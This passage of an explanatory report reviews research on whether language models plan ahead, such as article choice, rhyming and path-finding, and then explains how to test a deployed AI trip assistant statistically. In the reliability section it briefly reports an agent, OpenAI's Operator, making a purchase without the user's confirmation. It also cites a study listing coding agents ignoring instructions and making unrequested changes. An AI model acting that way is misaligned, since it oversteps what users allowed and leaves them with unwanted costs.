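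Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation, that the features for "accountant" promote "an" directly, just because the two words often occur together. They repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed, so that the planning features could act only directly. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence passed through other features, including those for choosing an article.

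A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1" in "there is 1 dog", where features for the number also influenced the verb. That is a good reply, though the lookahead is still only one word.

### Why the largest model was the most reliable

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had part of the mechanism, since amplifying their planning features made them more likely to write "an". But too few of these features became active on the prompts they failed. The largest model activated many of them much more consistently.

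This doesn't mean that planning begins at 14 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model chose between "is" and "are" perfectly. In a Spanish version of the task, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model chose "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it. The Spanish prompts also activated far fewer planning features than the English ones, and altering those features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 may be weaker in Spanish.

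Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted easier ways to reduce their errors, such as always writing "a". Ordinary training may also do little to encourage planning, because it always supplies the correct preceding text. A model that would have written "a" is still given "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from text it has written itself, may encourage planning more. Hanna and Ameisen did not test this idea, but it is a reason to be careful about applying their results to models with much more of that training.

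### Planning a whole line

The Qwen-3 models did much less planning when they wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines, and the largest model completed about 60% with an exact rhyme. It usually showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that track line endings in verse became active, and the model used the first line to find the sound it had to match. Anthropic's researchers had expected Claude to improvise in much the same way.

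To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

Backward planning also requires the words before the rhyme to suit it. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from the second lines that the model had written with and without the change. The model then filled in the missing word while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about as often after the original wording as after the new wording, so the model apparently had not adapted the new wording to the rhyme.

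Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen3 family, and reported implicit planning even in the smallest. In one example, Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when they steered it towards words ending in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

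Maar and colleagues also removed the last word and had the models replace it, but they first deleted the opening line, which removed the steering too. The models still often chose a word with the new rhyme, so the wording alone must have favoured it. This test is probably more sensitive, because the steering in the other study pushed the model towards the new rhyme regardless of the wording and could have hidden a small effect of the wording itself.

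The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In "golden light", the preparation comes just before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues looked more closely at Gemma 2 9B and found that the rhyme mainly affected its word choice towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found some short-range preparation in the larger Qwen-3 models, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Neither study found that these models routinely build a whole line around its last word.

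Small models may not plan even that much. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot line. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and they found no evidence that it had planned the rhyme.

### Where models use the rhyme

Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) asked where in the text a model keeps the information that determines its rhyme. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could predict the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models in all three families.

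Ma and Rui then checked whether the models used this information. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "fright" in one and "fear" in the other. They copied the activity at the line break from the "fear" version into the "fright" version. If a model relied on that activity, its second line should have ended in a word that rhymes with "fear", such as "appear".

This worked only in Gemma-3-27B, which produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of its completions. In every other model, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying the activity at the line break had almost no effect. Copying the activity at the rhyming word did change their rhymes, so they were evidently getting the sound from that word. As with the 10 in the number sequence, a probe could predict the rhyme from activity that the model wasn't using.

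In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced about 90% of the effect of changing the activity at the line break to five attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. These heads carried the rhyme from the last word to the line break.

The main results rest on only five pairs of prompts. The test checked the final rhyme but not the words leading up to it, so it bears only on the first condition. It also complicates the results of Maar and colleagues, who could steer all their models by changing the activity at the last word of the first line. That change may alter the model's representation of the sound it has to match, without affecting any plan for the second line.

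### How far ahead the information reaches

How far ahead a model plans seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models with the same design as GPT-3 Small, an early OpenAI model. They measured how much information a model's activity while reading the prompt contained about its state when it wrote each later token.

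When the models wrote sentences from an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. It lasted longer when the models had to find a route through a network of numbered points. On routes with two intermediate points, the activity contained more information about the second point than the first, as if the model had worked backward from the destination.

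Some networks had two correct routes and a decoy. When a model gave one correct route, its activity on the prompt contained more information about the other correct route than about the decoy. With ordinary training, it contained 7.6 times as much for short routes and 1.45 times as much for long ones. This suggests the models had distinguished workable routes from the decoy before answering. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured statistical relationships and did not intervene, so their results don't establish that the models used this information to choose a route.

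Looking ahead seems to be harder in problems with many dependent steps. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to predict final answers from internal activity during written reasoning. They studied Qwen3-32B and a smaller model trained for their tasks. One task was to decide whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list. The probes' accuracy stayed near chance until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. The model apparently worked out the answer only as it wrote.

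There is some evidence about a newer commercial model, but only from its answers. *The Depth Ceiling* (Yi Xu, 2026) tested how many steps of a path-finding problem models could plan without writing anything down. GPT-5.4 managed seven after seeing a few examples in its prompt, and specially trained versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. This task is much harder than choosing an article, but the plans are very short compared with the ones models can write out.

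### From an article to an itinerary

Choosing "an" because the next word will be "accountant" meets a precise definition of planning, but it is a single choice between two words, and the goal comes immediately after it. Planning a weekend in Chicago involves many actions that have to fit a timetable and a budget. None of the experiments with features tested whether a model internally represents a plan like that.

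We can't assume that the same mechanism would extend to such a trip. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 used different mechanisms for articles ("a" or "an") and couplets, and they describe the models' planning abilities as "piecemeal". If the mechanism for planning an article isn't used even to plan a line of verse, finding it is very weak evidence that a model can plan a project.

The results show that a model trained to predict the next token can take later words into account. They don't set an upper limit on what current products can do, because Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024 and the largest Qwen-3 model in the feature experiments had only 14 billion parameters. Planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 family, so GPT-6 Astra may well plan further ahead. Outside researchers can't check this with the same methods, which require access to a model's internal activity, and open transcoders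 for large models are still scarce.

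## Testing the deployed product

Buyers, journalists and regulators usually can't see a model's internal activity, and often can't see its full chain of thought, but they can test the product the way customers use it. Such a test can show how often people get the trip they wanted and whether they would have done as well without the product. It can't establish how the model arrives at a plan, and an outsider can rarely remove the planner or the search tool to find out what each contributes.

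### Collecting requests and intentions

A travel agency considering buying the trip assistant should test it on randomly chosen requests from its own customers, because a vendor will naturally demonstrate requests that work. Old requests are a poor choice, since their dates have passed and the customers may not remember what they wanted. An agency that expects 5,000 requests over the next few months could select 200 as they arrive. A journalist could ask volunteers about the next trip they plan to take. Neither the agency nor the journalist should use simulated customers instead.

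A random sample may contain few requests of an important kind. Suppose one request in five leaves out something essential, such as the date. The agency can sample extra requests of this kind, as long as it then weights the results to match its normal mix. If the assistant succeeds on 90% of complete requests and 40% of incomplete ones, a sample with equal numbers of each gives an average of 65%. On the normal mix, the success rate would be 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, or 80%.

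Customers should record what they want before they see any output. They can use a short form to list the purpose of the trip, their firm limits, their preferences and what the assistant may do without asking. Otherwise, someone who wanted a quiet weekend might see a lively itinerary, decide it sounds fun and report that the assistant understood what they wanted.

People who fill in the form first will probably write a more complete request than usual, which would make the test too easy. Participants should therefore write the request first, then fill in the form, and only then see the result. The assistant must not have access to the form.

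### Running the test and grading the results

Before the first run, the tester writes down the app version, the model's name if the product displays it, the subscription, the language, the location, the reasoning setting and any connected accounts. A tester who sends 200 requests in one afternoon could also reach a usage limit partway through. Apple, for example, began testing free daily limits on some Siri features in November 2026, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026).

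The best baseline is whatever the customer would otherwise use. For the agency, that might be an employee with a search engine. A cheap general chatbot would be a good baseline for deciding whether a specialized product is worth its price. The tester should choose the main baseline in advance to avoid the temptation to report whichever comparison looks best. The product and the baseline should receive the same requests at about the same time, because fares change.

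Graders shouldn't know which system produced an itinerary, so someone else can remove the systems' names, put all the itineraries into the same layout and shuffle them. The customer judges whether each one suits the purpose stated on the form, and another person checks the timetables and adds up the prices. An itinerary has to pass both checks.

Blind grading is harder when the assistant asks questions, because a customer who answered a question about dates may recognize the resulting plan. In that case, a second person can grade from the form alone.

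The tester should publish every failure, including refusals and timeouts, with its apparent cause. *Wink* (2026), a study of misbehaviour by coding agents, provides some useful categories: ignoring instructions, making changes nobody had requested, and getting stuck in a loop. An agent stuck in a loop may still have understood the request.

### How much 200 requests can show

Suppose the assistant succeeds on its first attempt at 160 of the 200 requests, or 80%. Another random sample would have given a slightly different figure. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is:

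0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 200) = 0.80 ± 0.055

The interval therefore runs from roughly 74% to 86%. If the agency had required a success rate of 90%, the assistant would clearly have failed. With only 50 requests, the margin would have been 11 points instead of 5.5, and cutting it to under 3 points would take 800 requests. The interval accounts only for chance in which requests were sampled, so it does not correct for a biased sample or a lenient grader.

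Now suppose the baseline succeeded on 144 of the same requests:

| | Baseline succeeds | Baseline fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistant succeeds** | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| **Assistant fails** | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| **Total** | 144 | 56 | 200 |

The two systems had the same result on 156 requests, so the difference comes entirely from the other 44. The assistant's gain is (30 − 14) ÷ 200, or 8 points. The margin of error is:

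1.96 × √(30 + 14 − (30 − 14)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = 0.064

The gain is therefore between about 1.6 and 14.4 points. The assistant is probably better than the baseline, but a gain near the bottom of that range might not justify the cost.

Using the same requests for both systems made this test more sensitive. If the agency had given each system a different 200 requests and got the same two success rates, the interval would have run from −0.3 to 16.3 points. Because that interval included zero, the agency could not have ruled out that the assistant was no better than the other system.

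Testing for rare but expensive errors requires much larger samples. Suppose the assistant makes no unauthorized purchases in 200 test requests. If the true rate were 1.5% of requests, there would still be about a 5% chance of that result. At a 1.5% rate, an agency whose 5,000 customers each made one request would have about 75 unauthorized purchases to sort out.

### Repeating the same request

A customer may want to know whether the assistant will work again tomorrow. If each run has an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that five runs in a row succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

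A very different assistant could have the same average. If it always succeeded on 160 of the requests and always failed on the other 40, it would also average 80%, but it would succeed five times in a row on 80% of the requests. The agency could learn which requests not to give this assistant. The agency would have to check every itinerary from the erratic one, though running a failed request again would often help.

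*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure the difference. The score for each request is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half the runs succeed. The predictable assistant scores 1, while the erratic one scores 0.36 over many runs, although its expected score is about 0.49 with only five runs per request. An assistant that fails every time also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

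The Princeton team tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of model releases, even as accuracy rose. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, so a buyer can't assume the same of current products, but it is a good reason to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues also reword the instructions and divide the new success rate by the old one. If the assistant's rate fell from 80% to 76%, it would score 0.95. Gains and losses can cancel out in this ratio, as they did in the paraphrase tests by Faghih and colleagues, so the tester should compare the results request by request.

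They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare disaster. One of their examples is OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The agency should likewise report unauthorized bookings separately instead of letting good itineraries offset them.

Running the same 200 requests five times provides less information about how the assistant handles other customers' requests than running 1,000 different ones. Counting every run as a new request would wrongly shrink the margin of error from 5.5 points to 2.5. If the assistant always responded the same way to the same request, the repeat runs would add no information about other customers' requests. Including several requests from one customer causes a similar problem, because people tend to repeat their habits and wording.

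### Updates and personal data

A company may change its product during the test or soon after. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) mentions that the efficiency of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, "improves daily". A tester could easily miss a change of model in a product such as Google's AI Mode, which no longer shows the model's name at the top.

Testers can alternate between the assistant and the baseline throughout the test, so that an update doesn't fall between them. They can also run a fixed set of requests at the beginning and the end to check for changes. With only 20 requests and a success rate of 80%, though, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, so this would reveal only a large change. Testers can at least date every run and repeat the test after a known update.

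Test results also depend on the personal data available to the assistant. An assistant with access to a customer's calendar may infer the right weekend, while the same assistant on a new account has to ask. A test with empty accounts could therefore make the product look worse than it is. Testing on customers' own accounts gives more realistic results, but nobody else can reproduce them, and some failures may be too private to publish.

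The best compromise may be to test both invented and real accounts. Accounts with an invented calendar and message history let other people check the results, and tests with a smaller group of consenting customers can show whether the findings hold for real accounts.

If the assistant remembers an earlier run, the next one is not an independent attempt, so the tester should clear its memory or use a fresh copy of the account each time. A hotel room booked in one run may also be unavailable in the next. Stopping each run before payment avoids this but leaves the last step untested.

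### Evidence from agents already in use

Companies already have records of how people respond to their agents, and a few studies have made some of this evidence public. Most of it comes from programming, so we can't learn much from it about how well agents plan trips.

In a study of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, as we would expect if it can tell to some extent when it is unsure.

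Only some of these stops were about unclear intent. In a separate sample, 35% of Claude Code's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%).

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude classified the reasons for stopping, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented the company from inspecting the conversations. The study shows that Claude asks questions, but not whether those questions were necessary.

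Interruptions are difficult to interpret because they depend on how people supervise the agent. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were also more than twice as likely to let it work without approving each action. Anthropic's suggested explanation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A rise in interruptions could therefore come from a more experienced user base rather than a worse product.

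People also object after the agent has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their records. The developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting that its code failed. Counting only interruptions would have missed about nine tenths of the objections.

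Baumann and colleagues report that agents rarely ask for clarification. This and Anthropic's finding can both be true, because people don't interrupt often either, so an agent could ask more often than people interrupt it and still ask rarely. The developers were also early adopters, and about 69% of the data came from Claude Code.

Pushback doesn't always mean that the agent misunderstood. "The test still fails" may mean that the agent understood the request but carried it out badly. Under the coding rules in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study of simulated users, a message is pushback if the person is reacting against the agent's work or claims, but not if the person is answering the agent's question or adding information it couldn't have had. For the trip assistant, "I said under $600" would count as pushback, but "my sister is coming too" would not.

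Despite these objections, a language model scored 87.5% of the *SWE-chat* sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. The sessions averaged about 13 prompts, so users had many chances to correct the work. A product test should report both the final result and the number of corrections. If the couple have to correct the dates, the hotel and the budget, they have done much of the planning themselves.

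The records may also omit sessions that people abandoned. The average success score was 73.2, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would fall to 65.9 if 10% of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, and to 51.2 if 30% had.

### Why popularity doesn't measure understanding

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. This is good evidence that people find the product useful, but little evidence of how well it understands them, because some of those hours may be spent explaining the same request repeatedly.

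Users' acceptance of the output is also weak evidence. Baumann and colleagues studied "vibe coding", in which the agent writes more than 99% of the code that the user saves. Users kept 65% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 56% when they shared the writing with the agent. But the vibe-coded sessions introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as the shared ones. Baumann and colleagues suggest that users may have kept more code because they checked it less.

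Satisfaction ratings have the same weakness. The couple may give the trip assistant five stars because it was quick and friendly, without knowing that it missed a cheaper bus. They may also rate it highly because they enjoyed the weekend, even though the hotel met only half of their requirements. Both ratings would be sincere, and the company should care about them. But to learn whether the assistant understood the request, the company has to compare the itinerary with what the couple wrote down beforehand.

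### Apple's more personal Siri

Sometimes a tester first has to check whether the advertised feature exists. In June 2024, Apple previewed a version of its assistant Siri that would understand a user's personal context, take account of what was on the screen and have more control over apps, according to MacRumors' *Siri Settlement Approved* (2026). Apple then promoted these abilities with the iPhone 16 before they were available.

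The National Advertising Division, a US self-regulatory body, examined Apple's advertising, including its website, which listed features under the heading "Available Now" (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims*, 2025). The division found that Apple had not properly supported this claim when it first made it for several features, such as image generation. It did not review the Siri claims, because Apple had told it about the delay and permanently withdrawn a video called "More Personal Siri". Apple disagreed with the findings about features it had since released, but agreed to follow the recommendations.

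Customers had already sued Apple in March 2025. In the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), dated May 5, Apple agreed to pay $250 million but denied any wrongdoing. The federal court in Northern California gave the settlement preliminary approval on July 17. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) states that the court did not rule on the merits and that the approval is not a finding of liability.

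The settlement covers people in the United States who bought an iPhone 16 model, an iPhone 15 Pro or an iPhone 15 Pro Max between June 10, 2024 and March 29, 2025. They have until December 21, 2026 to file a claim (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how iPhone users can get up to $95*). The order scheduled the final hearing for September 2027, but the court later moved it up to February 24, 2027. The settlement is not yet final as of early December 2026.

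The personalized Siri reached users in US English in September 2026 and in Korean in October, according to InternetUA's *Apple обіцяла революцію в iPhone 16, але тепер компанії загрожує великий штраф* (2026). Apple had advertised the Korean version for early April 2025.

South Korea's Fair Trade Commission announced on November 26, 2026 that its investigators had recommended fining Apple Korea. The fine could reach 67 billion won (about $50 million), according to *Apple Korea faces potential $50 mil. fine over 'deceptive' iPhone AI ads* (Lee, 2026). Apple disputes the investigators' conclusions and has six weeks to respond, and the commission has not yet ruled.

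These disputes were about when the features would arrive and what Apple told buyers, both of which are much easier to check than understanding. They did not settle how well the new Siri uses personal context. A tester could now put a friend's hotel recommendation in a text message, ask Siri to find the hotel, and compare the result with an ordinary search of the phone.

Companies may soon need such tests before they advertise AI in Korea. In June 2026, the Korean commission proposed requiring businesses to substantiate advertising claims about AI in advance, according to the legal publisher Chambers.

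### Wording the verdict

A verdict should specify the product, the dates, the requests and the baseline, and include a separate conclusion for each claim. It should be in the past tense because the product may run on a different model next month.

Suppose the agency's random sample contained 160 complete requests and 40 incomplete ones. The assistant succeeded on 144 of the complete requests and 16 of the incomplete ones. When the agency ran each request five times, the assistant succeeded every time on 96 of the 200. The agency could then write:

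| Claim | Verdict | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| It gets customers a suitable trip more often than our current method | Supported | "In November 2026, the assistant succeeded on 80% of 200 randomly chosen requests and our staff on 72%. The gain was 8 points (95% interval: 1.6 to 14.4)." |
| It understands what customers want | Partly supported | "The assistant met the customer's written purpose and limits on 90% of complete requests, but on only 40% of requests that left out something essential." |
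| It plans trips reliably | Unsupported: the test counts against it | "The assistant succeeded in all five runs on only 48% of requests. We had required 90%." |
| Its language model composes new plans | Unsupported: not tested | "We tested the whole product and could not tell whether the model composed the plans, recalled them or relied on other software." |

The distinction between the last two verdicts matters because a reader who sees only "unsupported" may think the agency showed that the model can't compose plans, when it never tested this. A company could still provide the missing evidence that the model can compose plans. To support the claim about reliability, it would have to improve the assistant or find a fault in the test.
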